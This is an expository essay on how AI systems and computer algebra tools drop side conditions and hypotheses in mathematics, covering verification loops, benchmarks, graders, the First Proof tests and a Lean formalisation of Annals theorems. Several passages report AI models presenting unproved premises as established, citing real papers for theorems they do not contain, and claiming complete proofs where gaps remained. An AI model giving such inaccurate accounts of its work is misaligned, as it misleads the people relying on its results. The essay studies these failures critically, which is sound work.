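A language model may suggest a clever substitution, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be right. Algebra systems are less inventive but more dependable. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2025) call guaranteed exact computation the algebra systems' "unique selling point" and expect even exceptional models to make some mistakes. Many developers therefore have the model propose a formula, the algebra system check it, and the model revise it if the check fails. This process can still lose a side condition if the check doesn't test for it.

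### Propose, check and revise

*Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Technion in Israel, presents a loop for computing integrals. When the model proposes an antiderivative, an algebra system differentiates it and subtracts the integrand. The result must be zero. A definite integral without parameters is a single number, so the loop can compare the proposed value with a numerical calculation.

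A wrong answer goes back to the model with the result of the check. For the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴), one candidate was x⁴sin(x⁴)/4, whose derivative has an extra term, x³sin(x⁴). The revised answer adds cos(x⁴)/4, whose derivative cancels that term. For the integral of x²ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1, the first candidate was (ln 2)/3 − 5/9, or about −0.325, which is wrong because the integrand is never negative on that interval. The revised answer, (2 ln 2)/3 − 5/18, or about 0.184, is correct.

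The model can also rewrite the problem instead of answering it. In one example, the algebra system failed to integrate x³ times logarithms of x + 2 and x + 3, and the model's answer was wrong. The model then suggested replacing x³ by (x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8. The algebra system confirmed that the two integrands were equal, and the model solved the new version.

Belyy and colleagues tested the loop on about 1,500 difficult integrals from benchmarks, university collections and the MIT Integration Bee. They report that the leading models did well at the first attempt, that feedback and rewriting each added verified solutions, and that rewriting helped weaker models more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole procedure cost an estimated $52.53 per 100 integrals, compared with $15.90 for the first attempt alone.

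A "verified solution" here is one that the check accepts, and the check can accept an answer that lacks a condition. Differentiation confirms the textbook formula for the integral of xⁿ without revealing the exception at n = −1. It can also overlook a jump. A standard substitution gives this antiderivative of 1/(2 + cos x):

(2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3)

The antiderivative has the correct derivative wherever it is defined, but it jumps at x = π. Using it to integrate from 0 to 2π gives 0, but the correct value is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. The missing condition is that the interval must not contain an odd multiple of π. The derivative check would not reveal this mistake, but the numerical check would if the user had asked for the definite integral.

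### What the model hears about

In *SymCode* (2025), the model writes a Python program that uses SymPy and receives only the error messages from running it. Cancelling x/x raises no error, so the model gets no sign that x must not be zero.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that works while the model is still writing. It evaluates both sides of each claimed equation at sampled values and interrupts the model only if they disagree. If it can't evaluate an expression, it lets the model continue. So even if the checker happens to sample an exceptional value, it might not interrupt the model, because a division by zero could count as "not evaluable" instead of as a failure.

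In *AMTFV* (2026), each request to the algebra system has a place for the variables, their domains and any assumptions about parameters. This lets the model specify, for example, that x is positive, but it doesn't show which further assumptions the algebra system made. Maple's table of user assumptions has the same limitation.

The model may also have to judge whether the tool is right. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave agents a false value, 156/5, for the integral of 4x² from 1 to 3. An agent with no instructions to verify submitted it. Another, told to reflect before finishing, differentiated the antiderivative 4x³/3, evaluated it at both limits and found the correct value, 104/3. This method can detect a false number but not a generic antiderivative, which can fail at special parameter values.

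*Grading the Graders* (2026) separates checks of correctness from checks of completeness. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 shows that 2 is a solution, but not that −2 is missing. The project's SymPy verifier included both kinds of check but didn't improve accuracy. On 20 problems, the model with the verifier solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. Most of the variation came from how the model split up the problems, and the test was too small and easy to show much about what completeness checks could do on harder ones.

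Developers also use the derivative check to choose training data. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) accepts a generated integral and its antiderivative if differentiation returns the integrand. A generic formula passes this test, so training on such pairs could teach a model to leave out the exceptions.

Cheb-Terrab, a longtime Maple developer, is building a product that checks each step against both Maple and Mathematica. In the developer's own test, six AI systems gave equivalent answers to only 21 of 100 undergraduate problems, so there are many ordinary errors to catch. But the product may still miss a dropped assumption, because both algebra systems can return the same generic formula, as they did for the forced oscillator.

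### The ASyMOB benchmark

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, measure how well models manipulate formulas. The benchmark, first released in 2025, starts from 100 problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions. Its authors added letters by hand, and a program then generated further variants, for a total of 35,368 problems. The variants are of three main kinds:

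- Symbolic variants add letters to the problem.
- Numeric variants put integers in place of those letters.
- Equivalence variants put in complicated expressions that equal 1.

The changes are meant to leave the method of solution alone. For example, the integral of x²eˣ is eˣ(x² − 2x + 2), and adding a letter F gives

∫ x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³

Both need integration by parts. The second formula also fails at F = 0, where it divides by zero even though the integral is x³/3. A sample question from the benchmark includes the instruction to assume that the added letters are real and positive. That excludes F = 0, so the formula is complete for that question.

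Average success fell from 74.6% on the original problems to 46.8% on the full set. SymPy by itself solved 39.2%. Running code more than doubled GPT-4o's score, from 16.8% to 35.3%, but o4-mini did slightly worse with code (76.1%) than without it (78.1%). All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The benchmark also contains problems that algebra systems fail to solve correctly. WolframAlpha gave a false value for one limit with three added letters. Shalyt and colleagues describe in detail only one problem, an integral, that needed both a model and an algebra system. GPT-4o alone got it wrong, and the standard algebra systems also failed. When the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by a substitution before writing code, Mathematica solved the simplified version. This is evidence that the combination can help, but one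 example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

### Ten expressions equal to 1

For the equivalence variants, Shalyt and colleagues list ten expressions that they describe as "identical to 1 for any Q and x". Two of them are, namely sin²(−Qx) + cos²(Qx) and cosh²(Qx) − sinh²(Qx). The other eight are undefined at some real values, including these:

| Expression | Some values where it is undefined |
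|---|---|
| ln(x)·log_x(Q)/ln(Q) | x or Q equal to 0 or 1 |
| −i(e^(iQx) − e^(−iQx))/(2 sin Qx) | Qx equal to 0 or any other multiple of π |
| sinh(ln(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1)))/(Qx) | x or Q equal to 0 |
| (log_Q(x/e) + log_Q(e))/log_Q(x) | x or Q equal to 0 or 1 |

In the first row, log_x(Q) is the power to which x must be raised to give Q, and it equals ln(Q)/ln(x). Multiplying by ln(x) and dividing by ln(Q) leaves 1, provided that neither logarithm is zero. This is a more elaborate version of x/x = 1, and again the result doesn't contain the variables that the condition restricts, here x and Q.

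The omission hardly affects the benchmark. It tests whether a model can simplify a complicated expression, and the intended simplification is clear. A gap at one value of x doesn't change an integral, and a limit as x approaches 0 doesn't use the value at 0. The original takes the limit from both sides, but the example variants take it from above, presumably because ln(x) is real only for positive x. The designers seem to have allowed for the condition in the questions but left it out of the caption.

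The omission would matter in other uses. In a sum over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first term would contain a logarithm to base 1, which doesn't exist. Adding "wherever the expression is defined" would make the description correct. Specialists in symbolic mathematics left this condition out, which shows how easily people omit such conditions even when no program removes them.

### Research problems with SageMath

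In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) tested 15 AI systems on 133 problems from recent research papers. Each system tried every problem twice, once by reasoning alone and once with up to 15 calls in total to SageMath and a documentation lookup service. The researchers chose the problems from a set of 633, keeping only those whose answers SymPy could represent and for which SageMath could be useful.

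Every system solved more problems with the tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the best result, rising from 67.7% to 75.2%. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, from 42.1% to 69.9%, and Kimi K2.7 gained only 1.5 points. The strongest systems typically finished in three or four rounds and apparently used SageMath to check answers they had already worked out. Several weaker systems often used up all their calls. Four problems were solved only in runs without tools. Snopov and Magai caution that the gain doesn't come from the algebra system alone, because the runs with tools also had documentation, different instructions and repeated attempts.

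One problem asked for two quantities attached to a family of knots, the first for every p ≥ 2 and the second for every p ≥ 4. GPT-5.5 computed examples with p up to 8 and saw that they fit the formulas p − 1 for the first quantity and (p − 2)/2, rounded down, for the second. Both formulas match the published theorem, though the examples don't prove them in general. The agent didn't have to discover where each formula starts to hold, because the problem gave the ranges. A study that grades only the final formula can't measure whether an agent would have found those ranges itself.

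### How graders treat a generic answer

Two correct answers can look different, so a grader has to recognise equivalent formulas. ASyMOB's grader subtracts the reference answer from the model's answer and checks whether SymPy can simplify the difference to zero. It also compares the two answers at five sets of random values. An answer needs to pass only one of these tests. For indefinite integrals, the grader allows the answers to differ by a constant.

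Snopov and Magai also started with SymPy, which accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then voted on each rejected answer. They accepted 747, nearly a third of all the answers counted as correct in the end. The votes were unanimous 97.2% of the time, and the researchers inspected 30% of the cases themselves. Most of these 747 answers were equivalent to the reference but written differently.

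Suppose a model answers xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) for the integral of xⁿ. If the reference answer also omits the exception n = −1, the difference between the two is zero, so SymPy accepts the answer and the three judges never see it. The solver has instructions not to drop conditions, but the first stage can't enforce them when the reference has dropped the same conditions. The same gap exists in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), where a model reviews an answer only if SymPy has failed to confirm it.

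If the reference does list n = −1 separately, SymPy will probably find a difference and reject the generic answer. In the SageMath study, the outcome then depends on the judges, who are instructed to lean towards "yes" if the answers seem to differ only in notation, packaging or a harmless factor, and towards "no" if the difference may change the mathematical object. A missing case should make them lean towards "no", but a judge who regards n = −1 as a technicality could lean towards "yes". ASyMOB's random test would almost certainly accept the generic answer even if the reference included n = −1.

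A grader can also penalise an answer that is better than the reference. Kahan's idea of choosing the constant of integration works for the integral of x²e^(Fx), where subtracting 2/F³ from the usual antiderivative gives one that tends to x³/3 as F approaches 0. ASyMOB's numerical test draws a new F each time and requires the answer to differ from the reference by the same amount. This answer differs by 2/F³, which varies with F, so it would fail the numerical test and pass only if the symbolic test counted 2/F³ as a constant. Listing the case F = 0 separately would also be a problem, because the benchmark asks for "a single expression".

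Neither study reports how many accepted answers lacked a condition. Researchers could get a first estimate by giving the judges a random sample of the accepted answers and asking where each formula fails.

### An exact check of the Jacobian counterexample

Some proposals, such as counterexamples, have no exceptions that could be left out. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found the counterexample.

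The Jacobian Conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Such a map is invertible if another polynomial map undoes it. Its Jacobian matrix lists the derivative of each new coordinate with respect to each old one. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that if the map is invertible, the determinant of this matrix must be a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that, conversely, every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant is invertible.

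*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the three polynomials:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The check has two parts. The first is to compute the nine derivatives, multiply out the determinant and confirm that it is −2. At the point (1, 1, 0), for example, the matrix has rows (13, 41, 8), (30, 52, 12) and (−4, −3, −1), and its determinant is −208 − 738 + 944 = −2. To confirm this at every point, a program can multiply out the whole expression. The determinant has degree at most 14, so it could contain up to 680 different terms, and every term except the constant must cancel.

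The second part is to confirm that the map sends different points to the same place. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It also sends two points with z = 13/2 there: one has x = 1 and y = −3/2, and the other has x = −1 and y = 3/2. No inverse can exist, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three. Any two of them would have been enough to show this. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) points out that, by an older theorem, every counterexample must send different points to the same place.

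The calculation only adds, subtracts and multiplies polynomials and exact fractions. It has no parameters, and it never divides by an expression that might be zero or takes a logarithm or root with a branch cut. If every term containing x, y or z cancels, the determinant is −2 for all complex x, y and z, so the person checking doesn't need to test sample points.

The counterexample depends on the number of variables and the number system. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends it to every higher dimension, but the conjecture remains open for two variables. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, the determinant −2 is zero, so the map no longer satisfies the conjecture's hypothesis. Huq-Kuruvilla (2026) modified the map for that case in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*.

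The software can still calculate incorrectly, as Mathematica's wrong determinants show. But checking the result with a second algebra system is a much better safeguard here than for integrals with parameters, because there is no assumption that both systems could drop.

### Testing the tool on solved problems

In Padhi (2026), *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, the fault was in the library that was supposed to do the computation. Padhi worked on the problems with Claude from June to August 2026. Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical background was one university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the programs and insisted on checks.

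A computer algebra library's routine for creative telescoping, a method for finding recurrence relations for sums and integrals, failed on the examples in the library's own documentation. Padhi found this by first trying each new tool on a solved problem and requiring exact agreement with the known answer. Padhi writes that they would otherwise have blamed the mathematics for the failure. The same practice led them to a sign error that had corrupted two days of results.

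Such faults can look like mathematical findings. In another program, a division in ordinary decimal arithmetic filled a matrix with rounding errors. The program then reported that no solution existed, no matter how large a search it tried. After losing time to cases like this, Padhi had the programs record how many candidate solutions they found before comparing them with the data. This count helped to distinguish a search that was too small from one that was set up wrongly.

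Padhi also labels claims as proved, machine-verified over a stated range, or supported only by data. A pattern from Chomp, a game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular grid, shows why the range matters. For one family of positions, the formula 2b − 3 gave the right number for b = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. At b = 7 it gives 11, but the correct number is 12, so stating the formula without its range would drop a necessary assumption. According to Padhi, Claude reported patterns confirmed on five consecutive values as confidently as identities it had verified symbolically.

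Testing a tool on problems with known answers reveals a dropped assumption only if one of those problems is an exceptional case, such as n = −1 in the integral of xⁿ.

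## Unproved premises in AI answers to research questions

A program can test a formula by putting numbers into it, but a proof written in prose usually contains nothing a program can evaluate. A reader therefore has to check the proof's premises, the statements it relies on, including the conditions of any theorem it uses. If one premise is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when all the reasoning after that premise is correct.

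First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians, has produced detailed reports of how this happens in AI proofs. The series began in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They already had proofs of roughly five pages or less, which they kept encrypted for about a week. Meanwhile, they gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the mathematician behind each question commented on the best answers. They did not formally grade the answers, but their comments suggest that the best answers to only two of the ten questions were essentially correct. One of these answers was more efficient than the human solution.

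Other systems did better while the questions were open to everyone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six. It was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped them.

### Hairer's question about a shifted random field

Martin Hairer's question is about probability measures, which assign a probability to every event. Two measures are equivalent if the same events have probability zero under both. For example, adding 1/2 to a random number drawn from a bell curve gives an equivalent measure, because the old and new bell curves are both positive everywhere. If the number is instead drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, adding 1/2 raises the probability of a result above 1 from zero to one half, so the measures are not equivalent. Adding 2 makes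 them mutually singular, which means that some event, here a result below 1, has probability 1 under the old measure and 0 under the new one.

Hairer replaces the random number with a random field, which is roughly a random value at every point of a three-dimensional space. The Φ⁴₃ measure from quantum field theory gives the probabilities for a field that interacts with itself. Hairer asks whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to the field produces an equivalent measure. The two measures are mutually singular for every such ψ, so they are never equivalent.

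In some runs, the model concluded that they are equivalent. The argument goes like this:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field measure, which describes a field without interaction.
2. The free field measure is equivalent to its own shift by ψ.
3. Shifting both measures in step 1 keeps them equivalent, so the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to its own shift.

Steps 2 and 3 are sound, but Step 1 drops an assumption about the number of dimensions. It is true in two dimensions but false in three, where the two measures are mutually singular.

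Correcting step 1 would not answer the question. According to Hairer, equivalence with the free field breaks down, in a certain sense, at dimension 8/3, but the borderline for equivalence under shifts is dimension 3. A measure that is not equivalent to the free field can therefore still be equivalent to its shifts. The difficulty is determining whether equivalence under shifts holds at dimension 3 itself.

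Hairer and Jacopo Peroni settle this with an event that distinguishes the two measures. They discard details of the field finer than a scale set by a number N and compute a cubic expression from what remains. For the original field, the expression grows more slowly than a power of log N with an exponent a little above 1/2. Adding ψ contributes a term that grows at least as fast as log N, so for large N the expression distinguishes the shifted field from the original.

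### Conditions missing from other answers

Abouzaid asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. In one proof, an AI claimed that the edges and the vertices have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. But every edge ends at a vertex, so any neighbourhood of the whole edge overlaps the neighbourhoods of its endpoints. The proof smooths the edges and vertices separately, so a change at a vertex can spoil the smoothing along an edge. Abouzaid thinks a lot of extra calculation could repair the proof.

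AI answers to a question from Shmuel Weinberger contained two false rules. One was a version of a standard theorem about fixed points, which are points that a map leaves where they are. Under the standard theorem, a map with a nonzero Lefschetz number has a fixed point if the space is compact, as a circle or a sphere is. The AI version also covered the infinite line. But moving every point of the line one unit to the right leaves no point fixed, and Weinberger calculated that this map's Lefschetz number, as the AI proof defined it, is −1.

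The other rule concerned the Euler characteristic, which for a solid such as a cube is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces. If a finite shape wraps evenly around another twice, its Euler characteristic is twice as large. For example, a sphere, with value 2, wraps twice around the projective plane, with value 1. Some AI proofs used the doubling rule for infinite shapes, but Weinberger built an infinite example in which both values are 1.

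Paul Nelson asked for a single function W that works for every object π of a certain kind. Some answers constructed a different W for each π. The two tasks differ in the same way as the statements "there is a number larger than every other", which is false, and "for every number there is a larger one", which is true. Nelson calls the requirement of a single W critical, because dropping it leaves a far easier question whose answer specialists already know. Only some of these answers included a note that the proof covered just the weaker version.

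Weinberger and Nikhil Srivastava also compared the conditions a proof uses with those the theorem needs, a check that can reject a proof without locating the wrong step. Srivastava had asked ChatGPT to prove an inequality between polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so a correct proof has to use the fact that the roots are real, and ChatGPT's attempt never did. Weinberger asked whether a compact manifold, a finite kind of space, can have a particular kind of group attached to it. The AI proofs used only two properties of compact manifolds. A published construction by Fowler has both properties and such a group, so those two properties alone cannot rule the group out.

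### An audit of eight proofs

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee looked systematically for unproved premises. They gave three of the First Proof questions, including Hairer's and Nelson's, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older mid-range model. They planned three runs per question but lost one of the nine to a usage limit, which left eight proofs, none of which was a correct solution.

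All eight answers contained at least one unjustified premise that the argument depended on. In one answer to Hairer's question, Flash wrote that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field measure and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". It gave no source or derivation, and the rest of the proof followed correctly.

The audit confirmed no invented citations, but it doesn't rule them out. A program extracted 22 references and matched 16 to real papers, leaving six unresolved. It accepted a match if one author's surname or half the words of the title agreed, and it matched one reference to a paper on gravitational waves. Even a perfect citation checker would have missed the "fundamental result", because Flash cited nothing for it.

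Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector for unproved premises. It works in two stages:

1. A program searches the proof for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument", "clearly" and "it is known".
2. A smaller Gemini model reads each sentence found, with the surrounding text. It flags the sentence if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and the visible text contains no proof or citation.

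The search found six sentences. The model returned a verdict on five and flagged all five, correctly according to the manual audit. The flags were in four of the eight proofs, so the detector missed the other four proofs.

Five out of five is weak evidence of accuracy, because a detector that is right only 55% of the time would achieve it in about one test in twenty. The test also had no sound proofs that could have set off false alarms. It didn't show whether the model can let a harmless sentence pass, because the program crashed on the only apparently harmless one, a "well-known" elementary fact, before the model could assess it. Human mathematicians constantly use phrases like "well-known", so the detector's usefulness depends on its ability to let harmless sentences pass.

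The four missed proofs contained none of the telltale phrases. In three of them, Flash applied real results where their hypotheses did not hold. For example, one answer to Nelson's question applied a published formula to an integral with an extra factor in the integrand. The formula is for integrals without that factor, and the factor is central to the question. In the fourth proof, on Hairer's question, Flash expanded powers of the shifted field by the ordinary rules of algebra, which need a correction in three dimensions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest a further check that compares each named theorem's hypotheses with the situation in the proof. They expect it would have caught the first three errors but not the faulty expansion, because Flash named no theorem in that step.

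The sample can't show how often AI proofs in general contain unproved premises. The researchers chose its three questions because First Proof's comments had already reported invented sources or unproved premises in answers to them. Only one person did the manual audit used as the standard for the detector. Flash was also weaker than the models First Proof tested in February, and newer models have since overtaken those.

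### Neglected special cases in EternalMath

In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed a larger set of failures. Their software turns theorems from recent papers into problems with a single computable answer. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, solved 49.4% of the problems. The team examined 100 failures on the medium and hard problems by hand and counted 246 errors, since one answer can contain several.

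One of Ma and colleagues' nine error categories is "boundary neglect", in which a model finds the general pattern but ignores singular or degenerate cases that break it. They call it "prevalent", and it is the category closest to a generic result in computer algebra. Gaps in knowledge made up 18.3% of the errors, misunderstood concepts 13.8% and slips in calculation 10.6%. The other six categories, including boundary neglect, together made up about 57%.

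The category also doesn't contain every dropped assumption. Using a theorem without checking its prerequisites counts as "logical hallucination", and extending a pattern from simple cases counts as "over-generalization". One over-generalised answer was about a graph that joins two arrangements of p objects, where p is prime, if moving all p objects around in one cycle turns one arrangement into the other. The problem asked for the graph's energy, a number computed from its eigenvalues, at p = 181. The correct formula is 2ᵖ⁻¹·(p − 1)!, where (p − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p − 1. The model worked out the case p = 3 and assumed that the factor of 4 it found there stays the same:

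| p | Correct energy | 4·(p − 1)! |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 384 | 96 |
| 7 | 46,080 | 2,880 |

At p = 181 the model's answer is too small by a factor of 2¹⁷⁸. Checking one more case, p = 5, would have exposed the mistake, because the two formulas disagree there.

Access to a Python interpreter raised GPT-5.2's score only from 49.4% to 51.6%. Code can prevent calculation mistakes, but most of the errors arose earlier, in the choice of what to calculate.

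### Stronger systems in June 2026

The next round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), introduced formal grading by 30 expert referees. It tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and check the work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and two others from UCLA and Princeton. The four systems returned 39 solutions to ten new problems. The editors rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed.

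According to the editors' summaries, at least 9 of the 22 failed solutions still relied on a claim that they neither proved nor supported with a valid citation. The referees noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

In at least three of the nine, the missing piece was a condition on a real result. The Princeton system used a theorem by Richard Schwartz about Möbius bands, the loops made by joining a strip of paper with a half twist. The theorem says that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, provided that the paper bends without stretching. Schwartz had written the problem for maps that do stretch and shrink the triangles making up the strip, so that nobody could apply the theorem directly. (Technical faults had also corrupted some of that system's runs.)

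One problem asked whether a randomly disturbed heat equation has at most one invariant measure, meaning a distribution of states that stays the same over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. Those exceptions can matter for uniqueness. For example, if a system stays forever in whichever of two states, A or B, it starts in, one invariant measure gives A probability 1 and another gives B probability 1. A statement that holds almost everywhere under the first measure may fail at B, so it can't rule out the second. The editors wrote that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The exceptions have probability zero, like the isolated parameter values that random tests miss.

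ProofCouncil's unproved premise was a claimed fact about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in linear algebra. One of the two citations for it proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

### The same false lemma from two systems

Another problem in the June round involved coins that each land heads with probability p and carry weights adding up to 1. The task was to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This property fails for three equal weights and p = 0.4, because at least two coins must land heads for their weight to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is 0.352.

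ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both claimed to prove the property for every p up to 1/3. Both relied on the same kind of lemma comparing weighted sums with unweighted ones, and on an estimate for unweighted sums. Neither the lemma nor the estimate was in the sources they cited. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version of the lemma, and noted that even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would imply an open conjecture. The UCLA harness runs on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the agreement between the two solutions was not independent confirmation, just as two algebra systems that drop the same special case do not confirm each other's answer.

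ProofCouncil's answer to this problem passed with a narrower claim that covered only some values of p. It proved the property for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also gave counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. The human solution is also partial, covering only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

Checking citations would have helped more in this round than in the audit of Flash. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper that doesn't contain it. Checking the source reveals that error, and would also have revealed the missing coin-toss lemmas. For the heat equation, the reader must also notice "almost everywhere" in the source and know why it matters.

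### The October 2026 round

Systems improved by October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five entrants, again tested on ten unpublished problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number that each solved:

| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
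| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that solutions counted as correct may still contain minor, easily fixed errors. First Proof (2026) adds in its announcement that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's.

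Each solution receives separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A dropped hypothesis lowers the correctness score like any other mathematical error, so the totals can't be used to count how many of the remaining failures it caused. They do set an upper limit for the strongest systems in this round. A dropped hypothesis could have caused failure on at most one problem in ten for ProofCouncil and three in ten for GPT-6 Astra.

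The October scoring also rewarded systems for recognising a gap in their own work. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and an unanswered problem scored 0. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a right one earns a full point, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. The systems had already admitted some gaps in June, when a wrong proof carried no penalty. On the heat equation, for example, the UCLA and Princeton systems said their proofs were incomplete, whereas ChatGPT claimed a complete one.

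Recognising a gap in a proof is different from noticing that the question itself lacks a needed condition. First Proof doesn't test the second ability, because its problems come with referee-checked solutions, and Ma and colleagues exclude problems that rely on unstated assumptions. Srivastava's inequality could test it if the examiner left out the words "real-rooted". The statement would then be false, and a model that returned a proof of it would fail.

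## Missing hypotheses found by formalising fifty published theorems

Human mathematicians also publish theorems that lack a needed hypothesis, even in the best journals. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often. The dataset, AnnalsChallenge, restates 50 theorems in the proof assistant Lean. Each is the main result of a paper published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top pure mathematics journal. The team, led from Imperial College London, mainly wanted to test whether Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, was ready for current research, and to give AI systems hard theorems to prove. They found the gaps in the published statements while formalising them.

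### How the team worked

The team read all 207 papers from 2020 to mid-2026, leaving out corrections and retractions, and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean. Ratings ran from 1, if Mathlib already had every definition, to 5, if writing the definitions would be a major research project. The team then wrote 50 statements by hand over ten months, starting with the easiest.

Mathematicians on the team compared each Lean statement with the paper, looking for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and misreadings. In a few cases the error was in the paper itself, so the team asked its authors what they had meant and whether the extra hypothesis changed their result.

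Three AI audits of every file followed. Claude Fable 5 did one, GPT-5.6 Sol the next, and Claude Fable 5 the last. The auditor had the paper and the Lean file, and its instructions were to look for subtle errors that made the Lean statement wrong or unfaithful. They suggested trying special cases, and said that a simple disproof of a statement would be "a wonderful outcome", since it would reveal a misformalisation, a formal statement that does not say what the original meant. People then reviewed the findings. The results were:

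| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant issue | 32 |
| Assumption missing from the paper, which made the published statement false | 7 |
| Mistake by the formalisers | 11 |

The formalisers' own 11 mistakes outnumbered the faulty papers, although specialists had already reviewed every file. Browning and colleagues don't say how many of these mistakes were missing hypotheses. They fixed all 11 before releasing the dataset, and by October 2026 nobody had found another.

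The AI checked only what was left after people had made their corrections, so these figures don't show that AI auditors are better than human reviewers. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes the human review removed, how many false alarms the AI raised, or which of the three audits found each problem.

### Ten slips in nine papers

An appendix lists ten slips in the published theorems, which Browning and colleagues call "essentially all trivial":

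| Subject of the paper | Correction |
|---|---|
| Lorentzian polynomials | Exclude a case with no variables |
| Thresholds | A size ℓ must be at least 2 |
| Selector processes, Theorem 1.2 | An average must be positive and finite |
| Selector processes, Theorem 1.3 | A collection must be finite |
| Algebraic integers | "Least" should be "greatest" |
| Families of singularities | The constant terms must be zero |
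| Marton's conjecture | A set must not be empty |
| Galois groups | The degree must be at least 3 |
| Fractal uncertainty | Two sets must be measurable |
| Dirichlet polynomials | T must be greater than 1 |

According to the appendix, human reviewers found the misprint about algebraic integers and the unstated condition that two sets be measurable, meaning roughly that they have a well-defined size. The AI audits found the other eight. Two of those eight are in the same paper, on selector processes, so the AI finds come from seven papers, which matches the number in the results above.

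Excluding the misprint, which is an error but not a dropped assumption, 8 of the 50 papers (16%) left out an assumption that their main theorem needed or that its author intended. The two papers in which people found the missing assumption must be among the 32 or the 11, so being among the 32 doesn't mean that the published statement was complete.

Six of the ten slips involve an extreme case, such as an empty set, no variables or the smallest possible degree. Someone who routinely tries the smallest permitted values would find most of them.

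### A logarithm that becomes zero

In *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019) study random subsets of a finite set X that include each element independently with probability p. They consider an increasing family F of subsets, meaning that adding elements of X to a member of F always gives another member. For example, if X is the set of possible edges on given vertices, F could be the family of all graphs that contain a triangle. The threshold of F is the value of p at which the random subset belongs to F with probability 1/2.

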